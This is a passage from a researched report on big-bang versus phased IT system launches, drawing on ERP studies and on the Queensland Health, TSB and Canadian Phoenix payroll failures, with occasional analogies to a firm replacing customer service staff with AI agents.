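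Johansson and Sudzina did not find the pattern they expected. Simultaneous launches were most common among companies with at least 250 employees (55%) and least common among those with fewer than 50 (44%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Growth, country, having a formal IT strategy and having IT represented on the board were not significantly related to the choice either. Johansson and Sudzina suggest that large companies may be able to afford a trial run before switching everything over. They also suspect that software vendors influence the choice, since vendors recommend simultaneous launches and supply tools for them.

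These results weaken the explanation that simultaneous launches went well only because the firms were small and simple. Firms that were better prepared or used certain vendors may still have been more likely to choose a simultaneous launch, and the pattern may differ elsewhere. In a North American survey by Palanisamy (2007), which Johansson and Sudzina use for comparison, 29% of organizations had used a big bang and 62% had phased their launch.

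### Gradual and radical change

Two other comparisons often come up in this debate, although neither is about the cutover itself. *Learning to Implement Enterprise Systems* (Robey, Ross and Boudreau, 2000) covers 13 North American manufacturers. Eight took a "piecemeal" approach, installing the software first and redesigning work later. The other five took a "concerted" approach and tried to change both together. A company using either approach could have switched its sites one at a time or all at once.

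In practice, the two approaches differed less than the companies had intended. The piecemeal firms had to adopt some new ways of working immediately because the software required them. The concerted firms were so daunted by the amount of learning that they postponed some of their plans. One of them had meant to reorganize work across departments but installed its modules in the old departments instead. Robey and colleagues found no evidence that the concerted approach helped companies learn the new system and processes.

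One firm that took a piecemeal approach rewrote the software to fit its processes instead of changing them. Eighteen months after the launch, the system ran so poorly that the company had to limit how many people could use it at once. This agrees with what Mabert and colleagues found about modification. A customer service firm that deploys AI agents may similarly be tempted to build elaborate workarounds to preserve procedures it designed for people.

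Robey and colleagues found that smaller steps helped users learn new ways of working. Some companies began with only a few modules, and others sent one experienced team from site to site. One ran its old system alongside the new one for six to eight months. But the evidence comes from interviews with managers at firms that the study's sponsor, Deloitte Consulting, helped select. It is also not entirely consistent, because PlastiCo (a pseudonym) sent a team from site to site and was still among the companies that the researchers judged less successful at adopting new ways of working.

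In a second, much larger comparison, *Both Radical and Incremental Digitally Enabled Change Work Well*, Woerner, Weill and Shah (2019) analyzed a survey of 4,047 companies for a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They reported that the risk of financial underperformance was 49% for companies making incremental changes and 51% for those making radical ones. "Radical" here means developing new digital products and trying new sources of revenue, which a company can do gradually or all at once.

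The risk figures also compare only averages. Woerner and colleagues define an approach's risk as the share of all companies that outperform the average company taking that approach. By this measure, the average incremental company did slightly better than the middle of the field, and the average radical company slightly worse. But two approaches can have the same average even if one produces steady results and the other produces a mixture of big successes and collapses. A firm worried about an irreversible mistake needs to know the chance of a collapse, which these figures don't measure.

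The companies taking the radical approach also spent more on technology, 14.5% of revenue against 8.5%. Among the best performers, incremental companies had profit margins 19 percentage points above their industry average, and radical companies 9 points above. Revenue growth was similar, at 15 points above average for incremental companies and 17 for radical ones. But these figures describe companies that had already succeeded, so they don't show how likely each approach was to succeed.

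### Performance after the switch

McAfee measured performance at a US high-tech manufacturer where every group involved in filling customer orders adopted a new system on the same day, with little change to the way they worked. Orders immediately took longer to fill and fewer arrived on time. Performance then improved along a learning curve, and within several months it was significantly better than before the launch. Mabert and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the research, put the improvement at four months after the launch. Changes in order volume, staff numbers or new product introductions could not explain the pattern well.

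McAfee studied one company and had no phased launch to compare it with, but the case shows that a wholesale launch can succeed even if it looks like a failure at first. This makes it harder to decide whether to roll back. If the customer service firm keeps its staff for three months after a wholesale launch but recovery takes four, it must decide whether to let them go while service is still worse than before. It would need to check whether errors are falling from week to week, because comparing service with its old level could lead the firm to abandon a system that works.

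A quick improvement can mislead managers too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do ES Packages Drive Convergence?* describes Mark Cotteleer's research on a company's regional operations after they adopted an ERP system. Performance improved at first, then declined for most of the first year in every region, and then began a long recovery. A review after the first few weeks would have missed the decline. The regions' results became more alike after the launch but later diverged, which Cotteleer links partly to differences in the support each region received afterwards.

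The later gains may depend on people who keep working on the system. Cotteleer and Bendoly (2006), in *Order Lead-Time Improvement Following Enterprise Information Technology Implementation*, studied Tristen Corporation, which had adopted ERP partly to fill orders faster. They linked the benefits of ERP to gains in the company's continuing process improvement efforts. A firm that dismisses its experienced staff on launch day may lose the people best able to make these improvements.

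In studies of many firms, those that adopt ERP tend to do better on a range of financial measures, despite a slowdown soon after the launch. Performance is related to when firms start using the system, not when they buy it, which is some evidence that the system itself contributes. But an average across all adopters can't show which way of launching works better.

### Whether most ERP projects fail

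People who warn against ERP projects often say that most of them fail. One early version of this claim is an opinion about disappointing benefits rather than a count of systems that did not work. Robey and colleagues, citing a 1997 article in the trade magazine *Datamation*, report that some critics believe about half of ERP projects fall short of their expected benefits.

IndustryWeek's *Finding ERP Success Easier than You Think* (2019) reports a survey with contrary results. Of 315 leaders at manufacturers and distributors that had deployed an ERP system, two thirds called their project successful or very successful, and only one respondent called it a failure. These numbers are probably too favourable, because respondents were grading their own companies' projects and a consultancy that advises on ERP collaborated on the survey. Cindy Jutras, whose firm carried out the survey, told IndustryWeek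 that she thought many respondents were overestimating their success.

The share of projects that "fail" depends mostly on the definition.

| What counts as falling short | Share of projects | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing late | 75% | Mabert and colleagues |
| Going over budget | 53% | Mabert and colleagues |
| Missing expected benefits | "About half", by critics' estimate | Robey and colleagues |
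| Company rates it less than successful | 33% | IndustryWeek |
| Company rates it a failure | 0.3% | IndustryWeek |

The first two rows come from one survey of manufacturers that had all installed their systems. Depending on the measure, that survey could support the claim that three quarters of ERP projects fail, that about half do, or that nearly all produce a system. It is fair to conclude from this evidence that most ERP projects finish late, but not that most fail, if failure means that the company could not use the system. None of these percentages is a good estimate of the chance that a wholesale launch will have to be reversed.

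In the IndustryWeek survey, 54% of companies that planned to go live within six months finished on or under budget, compared with 29% of those that planned to take more than a year. Project complexity may explain this difference, since companies with simple projects can plan to finish them quickly. A company with a complicated project might therefore gain nothing by setting itself a six-month deadline.

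### How large the overruns are

Failure rates also don't distinguish a small disappointment from a catastrophe. Cost records do this better. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) has data on 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, including 4,677 whose final cost can be compared with the estimate.

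The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean project cost 1.8 times the estimate. ERP projects did better, with a median of 0.9 times the estimate and a mean of 1.3 times. The means are higher than the medians because a few projects went far over their estimates. The most extreme was a minor software customization budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the large overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. It applies to projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about a tenth of those with usable data. For these projects, the probability that the final cost exceeds *x* times the estimate is approximately

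P(cost ratio > x) = (x/2)^(−1.3)

For a project that has already doubled in cost, the formula gives about a 41% chance of reaching four times its estimate (*x* = 4) and a 12% chance of reaching ten times (*x* = 10). The shape of this tail did not differ significantly between ERP and other kinds of project.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers shows a similar contrast between typical and extreme projects. In *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), the typical project among 1,355 in the public sector had no cost overrun, though projects took 24% longer than expected on average. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier) classed one project in six as a "Black Swan", and these went over budget by 200% on average. A manager who asks five peers about one project each has a 40% chance of hearing about no Black Swans, and could then reasonably, but wrongly,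 conclude that the risk is small.

In the model of the customer service firm, failure lost a fixed 20 points for each type of request. If losses from failed launches are instead distributed like these overruns, the average loss is well above the typical one, and a firm that plans for the typical loss will underestimate the value of a pilot.

It is less certain whether phasing would prevent the largest overruns, because the cost data do not include the launch method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns arise when a problem in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, about half of which had no links that could spread a problem. One component was linked to 75 others and another to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one component went over budget and the same overrun spread along its links. The totals also approximately followed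 a power law.

The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce the pattern, but the researchers built the highly connected components into it. If they are right about the cause, phasing helps most when it separates the parts. Moving ERP modules one at a time does not separate them, because they share a database. Moving the ten types of request on different dates does not separate them either, if one agent handles them all with the same refund policy.

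The true distribution of losses is probably worse than these figures suggest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share data. They also counted the cost of delivering each system but not the cost of operating it afterwards, so a payroll system that was delivered on budget and then underpaid thousands of employees would count as having no overrun.

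## Inquiries into failed system launches, and why few were reversed

Inquiries and regulators' reports describe two failed launches in unusual detail. One was the 2010 payroll switch at Queensland Health, the public health service of an Australian state, and the other was the 2018 migration at the British bank TSB. Unlike an ERP replacement, TSB's project replaced a core banking system, which holds accounts and processes payments, but investigators closely examined the bank's decision to move nearly everything in one weekend. Both launches caused months of disruption, and neither organization returned to its old system.

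### Queensland Health's payroll

On 14 March 2010, Queensland Health began paying about 78,000 employees through SAP's payroll software and a rostering program called Workbrain, which IBM had set up to work together. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), the payroll involved 13 awards (legal documents that set pay and conditions), 205 allowances and about 24,000 combinations of pay groups and rules. Before the change, clerks using the previous payroll program, LATTICE, had to correct about a fifth of pays each fortnight.

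The state had planned to introduce the new software department by department, and it had run a pilot. In March 2007 the Department of Housing adopted the SAP payroll for 1,200 to 1,300 employees under a single award. IBM intended to give Queensland Health the same version with few changes, for about A$6 million. This second step was about 60 times the size of the first and involved far more complicated pay rules.

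Even so, the pilot produced useful warnings. Housing staff had not understood how the change would affect them, many pay adjustments were still unprocessed when the system went live, and pay runs took so long that they locked users out. IBM agreed in its contract to prevent these problems from happening again, but the Audit Office found that all of them recurred at Queensland Health.

In July 2009 the project team did a parallel run for a tenth of employees and compared their pay person by person. It kept changing the software for the next eight months without repeating the comparison. Its other tests compared only fortnightly totals, which can agree even when many individual pays are wrong, because paying one nurse $200 too much cancels out paying another $200 too little. An early comparison found a gap of A$1.2 million between the systems. By February 2010 the gap was only A$30,000, but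 that test left out overtime and casual staff, who later reported serious problems with their pay.

SAP recommended a full parallel run before the launch. The project board declined because the task was too large and complex, but the payroll's size and complexity were also reasons to expect errors.

A retired judge later led a public inquiry. Its report, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013), relies heavily on evidence from Brett Cowan, who managed the user acceptance testing, in which future users check that software does what they need. The project had allowed 11 weeks for this testing, but it took more than 14 months and four rounds, each of which uncovered many defects. Cowan warned in his final report that the tests had covered only about 60% of the situations the payroll would have to handle, and that the other 40% probably contained defects too.

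The failure took about a month to become clear. Jane Stewart, a manager at CorpTech, the government's IT agency, told the inquiry that she considered the first pay run a success. The second run, on 4 April, was the first that had to process changes to earlier fortnights, such as a shift swap that a hospital reported late. Overnight processing slowed, and errors in the link between Workbrain and SAP built up faster than CorpTech had expected. On 18 April an error halted the third run, and Stewart said staff would have gone unpaid if two specialists had not found a way to finish it. Over this period many employees were paid too little, too much or nothing.

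IBM argued that Queensland Health's own procedures were to blame. The health service had just moved roster processing from individual hospitals to regional hubs, where clerks did not know the people whose shifts they were entering. Managers had also told employees to take every pay question directly to the payroll staff, who were soon overwhelmed. Chesterman accepted that such changes made matters worse but concluded that the software itself was defective. CorpTech and its contractors made 422 defect fixes over the next two and a half years.

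The Audit Office found no contingency plan for the launch, not even a procedure for employees whose pay was missing or wrong. In April the government set up a project to stabilize the new payroll, and it dealt with the backlog largely by hiring. Payroll staff rose from 650 to about 900, and then to 1,010 by May 2012. In August 2013, the Queensland Government (2013) said it still took more than 800 workers to pay everyone each fortnight. iTnews' *More than $70m on, legacy systems haven't budged from Qld* puts the total cost at A$1.2 billion, compared with about A$6 million in IBM's original contract.

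### TSB's migration from Lloyds

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but continued to run on Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB the following year and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's own system, which its IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* gives the expected saving as £160 million a year. Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, TSB moved the accounts of about 5.2 million customers, along with most of the systems behind its branches, call centres and internet banking.

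Accounts differ on whether this was a big bang. In evidence to Parliament, TSB called it "a phased migration". TSB (2019) explains that cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app had moved earlier. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the bank's two regulators, describes a "predominantly single migration event" in its *Final Notice* (2022). Both descriptions are defensible, because TSB did migrate in phases but left most of the risk for the last one. The Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator, points out in its own *Final Notice* (2022) that the services already running on the new system were technically simpler and involved a less complicated chain of suppliers. Their good performance was weak evidence about the rest, yet TSB's board took it into account when deciding to proceed.

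TSB also held nine dress rehearsals and a live pilot with more than 1,600 employees, or roughly one for every 3,000 customers. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB commissioned to review the migration, concluded that the pilot was too small to uncover the problems that arose with the full customer base.

TSB's failure to test both of its data centres together mattered more than the size of the pilot. The new system ran on two centres that were meant to be identical and to share the work, so that customers would notice nothing if one failed. TSB had planned to test both together, but around the end of February 2018 its IT managers agreed to test only one because they were worried about disrupting services that were already live. They treated this as a technical matter, did not document it and did not tell the board. The two centres were set up differently in places.

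The data arrived intact, and by TSB's account every balance was correct to the penny, but many customers could not reach their money. On the Monday after the switch, about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. Among customers who did get in, 59% of attempted payments failed on internet banking and 48% failed on the mobile app. About 440 people could see the accounts of someone linked to them, such as a relative who had given them power of attorney.

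Customers who could not log in phoned instead. TSB had staffed its call centres for up to 50% more calls, but another configuration fault left it with about a quarter of its planned line capacity. Callers waited around 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Many then went to a branch, where the counter software was crashing. The new system had replaced all three ways of reaching the bank at the same time, so customers who switched from one to another met faults there too.

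TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. It received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress in the first year, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £48.65 million.

The Prudential Regulation Authority calls TSB's move from Lloyds's system irreversible and writes that a rollback was "largely impossible" once the data had moved. TSB therefore needed strong plans for coping with a failure, but its plans covered only the first 48 hours of an incident, and its practice exercises assumed that staff would fix any fault within a few days. TSB had prepared only for the failures it considered likely, and it told the Financial Conduct Authority that it would not have launched if it had thought an incident of this scale might occur.

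### Whether staging would have helped TSB

According to Slaughter and May, quoted in Computer Weekly, moving everything in one event is "the fastest, cheapest and least complex way to proceed", provided that the bank understands the risks and tests the system robustly. The firm criticized TSB's executives, however, for never giving the board a full range of options. ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* (2019) adds that the board did not discuss the choice substantively, and that neither the board nor the executives took outside advice on it.

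TSB's board disagreed with parts of the review. It regarded the mismatch between the data centres as a key cause of the disruption, which the volume of enquiries then made worse. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives this view some support, as it thinks that testing both centres together would probably have found the fault that made internet and mobile banking unavailable. The Prudential Regulation Authority says only that a chance to find some of the faults was lost. If the FCA is right, more thorough testing might have made the same weekend launch much less damaging.

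Phasing would have limited how many customers encountered the faults that testing missed. IBM, which TSB called in after the launch, described helping another financial firm move to a new banking system. They ran several trial migrations, rolled each one back and fixed what had gone wrong. They then opened the real system to the project's own members, followed by other staff and selected groups of customers, before opening it to new customers in general and starting to move existing ones.

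That method would not have caught every fault early. A fault that appears only when hundreds of thousands of people log in at once will not show up with 1,600. But TSB would have reached that load while some of its customers were still on Lloyds's working system.

### What closed the way back

The old and new systems hold the same records at cutover, but the records diverge once people start using the new system. If a bank switches on Sunday and restarts the old system on Tuesday, every balance returns to what it was on Sunday, and the wages and rent that customers received or paid on Monday are missing. The bank's existing conversion software only translates old records into the new format. To keep Monday's transactions, the bank needs software that translates them into the old format, and someone has to write and test it before the launch.

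A launch is harder to reverse after a partial failure than after a total one. If TSB's new system had refused every payment on that Monday, there would have been few transactions to copy back to the old system. But about half of the mobile payments went through, so the new system held a day's transactions that the old one lacked. A customer service firm that gave its work to AI agents would face a similar problem. By the second day the agents would have promised refunds and changed delivery dates, and employees returning to the phones would need a reliable record of every promise and change.

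For Queensland Health, returning to LATTICE, its old payroll system, became harder with each pay run, because a payroll system uses data from past fortnights to calculate corrections, leave and tax. About 1,070 people joined or left the service in a normal fortnight. If it had returned after three pay runs, clerks who were already behind would have had to re-enter some 3,000 of these changes, along with three fortnights of rosters for everyone else.

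The arrangements around a system change too. When Queensland Health switched its payroll, it also introduced new fax servers to carry the rosters and separated the staff who handled rosters from those who handled pay. Restarting LATTICE would have involved restoring the previous arrangement or adapting LATTICE to the new one. Each change was small and had its own justification, but because they were all made on the launch date, a rollback would have had to cover all of them. The shared date also made the causes of the trouble harder to separate, which is partly why IBM and the state could still argue about them three years later.

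Support for the old system may also run out. The vendor of LATTICE stopped supporting it in 2008, when the new payroll was supposed to be almost ready. The vendor no longer provided Queensland Health with updates for new taxes or pay agreements, and CorpTech kept the program stable by changing it as little as possible. The new payroll arrived 18 months late. Late projects are often troubled, so Queensland Health became more likely to need the old system as a fallback while that system was deteriorating.

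TSB's old system was in much better condition. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes the Lloyds platform as stable and resilient, and TSB's contract allowed the bank to use it until 2024 and to have another company run a copy. TSB's board chose to give up these options on 10 April 2018, when it approved a formal notice to Lloyds that committed the bank to leaving by migration. The final report on how the new system performed under load arrived on 17 April, a week after that commitment, though TSB could still have postponed the switch.

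The two cases differ in how quickly the failure became apparent, which affects how long a rollback needs to remain possible. Queensland Health's first pay run gave little cause for a rollback, and by the time the third one did, the old records were weeks out of date. TSB's managers knew something was badly wrong within about an hour of reopening internet banking, but even then the bank had no way to roll back.

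Once an organization can no longer go back by any of these routes, repairing the new system may well be the right decision, so the lack of rollbacks in the record is not evidence that managers were stubborn after the launch. Birmingham City Council moved its finance and personnel work from SAP to Oracle in April 2022 and could not produce reliable accounts from the new system. It chose to implement Oracle a second time instead of going back to SAP. These organizations had so few options because of decisions they made earlier, when they could still have delayed the launch.

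### How warnings became accepted risks

Both projects had stage gates, and both passed through them with problems unresolved. At Queensland Health, one gate required the main Monday stage of the pay run to finish within six hours. In December 2008 it was taking more than ten hours. A committee of officials let IBM pass anyway, based on a plan for improvement. Chesterman calls this a "grave error", because the contract made passing the test a condition and the state could have used the failure to reset the whole project.

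A later gate depended on the number and seriousness of defects. Testers rated each defect from 1, which would stop the launch, to 4, which was cosmetic. In July 2009, with the software still failing, the project board revised the definitions, and some defects moved from 2 to 3. It also changed the rule for leaving the test phase, so that defects rated 2 no longer blocked the launch if there was a plan to manage them. The board did this because it believed staff could work around many of these defects without paying anyone the wrong amount. But one defect that moved from 2 to 3 made Workbrain slow to publish rosters, and the Audit Office found that it contributed to the delays after the launch.

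The new payroll passed the revised test in January 2010. Relabeling the remaining defects had not fixed them, but reports to senior managers now showed that the project had met its criteria. IBM also had a seat on the board that was judging its work.

The main argument for launching was that LATTICE might collapse and leave everyone unpaid. Anthony Price, who directed the project for Queensland Health, told the inquiry that the choice was between that risk and the risks the testers had identified. Each month of delay would also cost the state about A$1 million, LATTICE might not be able to handle the new pay agreements that were due, and the staff were exhausted. On the morning of the launch, the chair asked each person at the meeting, and nobody objected.

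The state's lawyers maintained that the danger from LATTICE was real. They could cite a consultant's 2007 analysis and the two people who knew the program best, payroll director Janette Jones and Philip Hood, who led the team that kept it running. Jones thought LATTICE could possibly have lasted another six months, but she expected a real delay to take up to two years. Hood said CorpTech would have gone on supporting it because there was no alternative, though at growing risk.

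Chesterman rejected the state's argument. Even if the risk was high, he wrote, the board still had to weigh it against Cowan's warnings, and nobody had seriously investigated other ways to keep LATTICE going. An expert witness, David Manfield, summed up the attitude as "Plan A or die". Later events also count against the belief that collapse was imminent. A state audit for 2015–16, reported by iTnews, found that Queensland's emergency services were still paying their officers with LATTICE years after its vendor had stopped supporting it, although that was a separate payroll and does not prove that Queensland Health's would have survived.

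The project had been hard to stop for some time before the launch. In July 2009 Price signed a long memorandum for the health minister that described poor software, confused responsibilities and a risk that IBM and CorpTech would sacrifice quality to meet a deadline. His superiors agreed with much of it but raised the issues orally instead of passing it on. Natalie MacDonald, a senior official, said that by 2010 the state was "so far in that you had to actually keep going".

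TSB was working to a deadline, though it faced no comparable threat. Its managers first aimed for November 2017, a target they later admitted had been "deliberately ambitious" and based on very little information. In September 2017 they decided to draw up a new plan. Nine days later, almost a month before the plan was finished, TSB announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018. The project soon fell behind again. Tests that should have run in sequence ran at the same time, and the last ones ended the day before the board met to decide whether to go ahead.

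TSB's board received a 972-page memorandum with signed statements that each part of the bank was ready. Some of the evidence behind these statements was thin. A letter from SABIS about its own and its main suppliers' readiness consisted partly of what the Financial Conduct Authority calls "statements of good intention or expectation", and several tests were still outstanding when SABIS wrote it. Tech Monitor quotes Slaughter and May's finding that TSB had also left several major categories out of its defect count.

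A delay can also do harm by moving a launch to a worse time of year. Hershey, the American confectioner, had planned to switch on new systems for taking orders, planning and shipping in April 1999, when demand for sweets is low. The launch slipped to July, as shops were beginning to order for Halloween. Hershey had the sweets in its warehouses, but because of faults in the new systems it could not get many of them to customers on time, and it missed sales in its most important season.

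### Cisco's single launch

Queensland Health and TSB both took a very large final step after incomplete testing, so their failures cannot show whether the size of the step or the incomplete testing did more harm. Evidence from companies that tested badly, launched everything at once and still succeeded would help, but inquiries rarely cover them.

Cisco, the networking equipment maker, came close to being such a company. At the end of January 1995, about nine months after its board approved the project, it replaced its order, manufacturing and finance software with an Oracle ERP system in a single cutover. At first the new system broke down almost every day, and the share of orders that Cisco shipped on time fell from about 95% to 75%. As at TSB, the team had not found out before launch how the system would perform under a full load, because it had tested processes one at a time on part of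 the data. Returning to the old software was also unattractive, since it had failed so badly a year earlier that the company largely stopped for two days.

Cisco nonetheless had a stable system after about three months. Its main problem was undersized computers, which are easier to fix than thousands of wrong pay records. Cisco's hardware contract had promised a level of capability rather than a list of machines, so the supplier had to pay for the extra capacity. The people who had built the system, many of them among the company's best employees, stayed to fix it. Delays were also less serious for Cisco's customers, who were inconvenienced by late shipments of network equipment, than for Queensland Health's nurses, who were waiting for their wages.

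## What organizations lost when experienced staff left

At Queensland Health and TSB, the main obstacles to going back to the old systems were records, contracts and software. When Canada's federal government replaced its payroll system, it also let go many of the people who knew how to run the old one, and it later added more pay staff than it had cut.

### Canada's Phoenix payroll

In 2009 the Canadian government began to overhaul pay for 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) describes a 40-year-old system in which about 2,000 pay advisers did much of the processing by hand. When an employee earned a promotion, worked overtime or took parental leave, an adviser adjusted their pay. Advisers also answered questions and corrected errors.

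Under the overhaul, all 101 departments would switch to Phoenix, a commercial software package that IBM helped customize. Forty-six of them, with about 70% of the employees, would also send their pay work to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. By early 2016 the government had eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions in those 46 departments and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at the centre. The other 55 departments kept their own advisers, about 800 in total.

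Each adviser at the centre therefore had to do the work of 2.6 former advisers. The increase is smaller if we count employee files. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that an adviser used to handle 184 files on average. The department in charge of pay expected this to rise to 200 after the work was centralized and to 400 with Phoenix, 2.2 times the original number. Most of the C$70 million a year that the government hoped to save depended on this increase.

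The centre's location made it harder to keep experienced people. Goss Gilroy Inc.'s *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent government-commissioned study, reports that the decision to build the centre in Miramichi came with a promise to replace jobs lost when a federal firearms centre closed. Many advisers chose other work over moving to Miramichi.

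### A backlog that began before the software

The centre finished hiring in January 2015, so its new workforce used the old software for 13 months before Phoenix went live. By July 2015 its advisers could handle only about 150 files each, fewer than advisers had handled before the change. At that rate, the centre could serve about 69,000 employees, but it had already received the files of 92,000. The Auditor General of Canada attributes the shortfall largely to a lack of training and experience.

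The centre was eventually to serve 184,000 employees. If each adviser handled 150 files, that would have taken about 1,230 advisers, slightly more than the number of positions the government eliminated. Moving the work to one place had therefore not yet saved any labour, and the planned saving depended entirely on software that nobody had used.

The Auditor General of Canada's count of pay requests waiting at the centre includes changes such as a new address as well as corrections to wrong pay.

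| Date | Outstanding requests | Employees waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2015 | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| 31 January 2016 | 95,589 | 35,912 |
| 30 April 2016 | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| 30 June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 |

The backlog more than doubled in the year before the launch. Some of this growth came from departments still transferring their files and unprocessed requests. But in most months of 2015 the centre also received more requests than it processed, as one would expect if its advisers had too many files.

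Staffing was only one cause of the problems that followed. The backlog grew by about 4,500 requests a month in the year before the launch and by about 37,000 a month in the three months around it. Phoenix could not process retroactive pay automatically, for example, so requests for temporary promotions eventually made up about a quarter of the backlog. Pay advisers also could not use parts of the system for about five of every ten working days, because entering some kinds of data while it was calculating pay caused errors. The centre was also taking on the other 92,000 files. The loss of experienced staff left it with no spare capacity for any of this.

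The pay department knew about the shortfall seven months before the launch, but it did not hire more advisers or lower the number of files it expected each to handle. It could have checked whether advisers could handle 200 files with the old software before assuming they would handle 400 with the new one.

### Cuts to the software and cuts to the staff

The plan for 550 staff assumed that Phoenix would automate much of their work. In 2012 IBM estimated that building and launching the system would cost C$274 million, but the government had approved only C$155 million. The executives in charge did not ask for more money. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay and emails telling employees and managers what they needed to do. They also left some functions untested and assigned fewer people to the project.

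Each missing function meant more work for someone, but the department did not change its staffing plan. Goss Gilroy Inc. found no sign that anyone had reviewed the business case as the project changed. In 2012 the department updated its estimate of the annual savings, which fell by only C$1 million, to C$78.1 million. The expected sources of those savings changed much more. Savings from employees and managers entering their own information fell from C$46.9 million to C$17.6 million, while savings from combining the new centre with the new software rose from C$13.7 million to C$35.3 million. The total therefore depended more on the centre's productivity.

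An organization planning to replace staff with AI agents could make the same mistake. Suppose the customer service firm expects agents to handle all ten types of request and gives notice to 90 of its 100 employees. Testing then shows that the agents can't yet handle billing disputes, so the firm postpones automating them. Unless it also withdraws some of the notices, it will lose the people who handled billing disputes before agents can do the work.

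### Two waves in two months

Phoenix was nominally deployed in phases, going live in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 in late April. The original plan allowed seven months between the two waves, but executives cut the gap to two months to save time and money.

The two months between the first wave of the Phoenix pay system and the rest of the rollout were too short to learn from the first wave. The Auditor General of Canada found that the pay department took four months to recognize that it had serious pay problems, and about another year to understand them better. By the time it recognized them, every department had been using Phoenix for roughly two months. Even the original seven-month gap would have left only three months to find and fix the causes.

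The executives had not planned to use the gap for improvements either. They intended to add the important missing functions only after all 101 departments had moved, so the second wave would get much the same software as the first, whatever the first users discovered. In terms of the customer service model, the government bore some of the burden of running two arrangements but gained almost no information from it.

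A pilot might have provided the information earlier. The department had planned to try Phoenix in one department while the old system continued to process that department's pay. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because the software was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, which was evidence that the system was not ready. Rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch, so they went ahead without one. They did not assess what they would lose by cancelling it.

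The executives had another chance to change the launch plan in February 2016. Gartner, which the government's central management office had hired to assess readiness, recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and keeping the old system running alongside the new one. Its report arrived 13 days before the launch. The Auditor General of Canada found that the executives did not consider Gartner's recommendations before going live.

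### How the layoffs fixed the launch date

Phoenix's contingency plan, completed less than two weeks before the launch, mostly covered what to do if the system stopped working altogether. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff solved the problem. Nobody tested the plan. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, a later review by the department in charge, acknowledges that there was no viable way to go back.

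The old system relied on manual work by pay advisers, so restarting the software would not have restored the service unless enough advisers were still there.

The layoffs also made it hard to delay the launch. Many advisers had received notices that took effect on 1 April 2016. According to Goss Gilroy Inc., postponing their departure would have broken terms the government had agreed with the unions, unless senior officials obtained an exception. Beth Bell of IBM testified that Phoenix executives had told her the launch could not wait because the advisers already had their notices (quoted in House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Report 1, Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*, 2018).

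The executives made a similar argument to senior officials in January 2016. They warned that if Phoenix was late, there would not be enough money or pay advisers to keep the old system running. This was probably true by then, largely because the government had started cutting positions before it knew whether the new system worked. A delay would normally have been the safer choice, but the cuts had made it risky too.

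Leaving the old arrangement alone would also have been risky, because the government was already losing knowledge. Goss Gilroy Inc. describes ageing software that depended on specialists who were leaving at a high rate, and a 2010 audit had quoted the department's view that the system was "close to imminent collapse". Pay advisers were also moving frequently between departments. But these problems were reasons to hire and train successors before replacing the system, and they made it riskier to lose more specialists during the change.

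### The departments that kept their advisers

The available figures do not allow a comparison of pay problems between the 55 departments that kept their advisers and those that lost them. If employees in the 55 departments had fewer problems after switching to the same software, that would suggest that losing experienced staff caused much of the harm.

In spring 2017, the government began collecting the first backlog figures for departments that did not use the centre. It had not finished when the auditors ended their work that June. The growth from 95,589 requests to 494,534 therefore covers only the departments that used the centre, and the others may also have had backlogs.

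The Auditor General of Canada used a sample to estimate how often employees across the government received the wrong pay. About 30% had an error in April 2016, and 51% did a year later. But the published rates combine departments that used the pay centre with departments that did not. They also begin after the first wave of Phoenix, so they don't show how much worse the new system was than the old one.

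Other evidence suggests that keeping advisers did not protect departments from every problem. The auditors looked closely at seven departments, two of which still processed their own pay, and all seven had serious difficulty sending Phoenix accurate information on time. Advisers in the two departments that processed their own pay were also mostly dissatisfied with their Phoenix training.

Even with complete figures, the two groups would be hard to compare. The government chose departments for the centre partly by which personnel software they used, and Phoenix had to exchange data with that software. A difference in pay errors could therefore reflect a better connection between systems, simpler pay rules or more experienced staff. The best evidence that the staff cuts did harm is the fall in files per adviser before Phoenix arrived, because advisers were still using the old software.

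### Hiring people back

The government responded to the backlog largely by adding people. It opened new pay offices around the country, hired advisers for the centre and trained staff in departments that no longer had their own pay advisers. The Auditor General of Canada found that departments had added, or planned to add, almost 1,400 people to the 550 at the centre, some of them new employees and others moved from different jobs. This more than replaced the 1,200 positions they had cut. In June 2018 Marie Lemay, the deputy minister in charge of the pay department, said it had more than 1,600 pay staff, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. She listed the loss of "critical capacity and expertise" among the causes of the failure.

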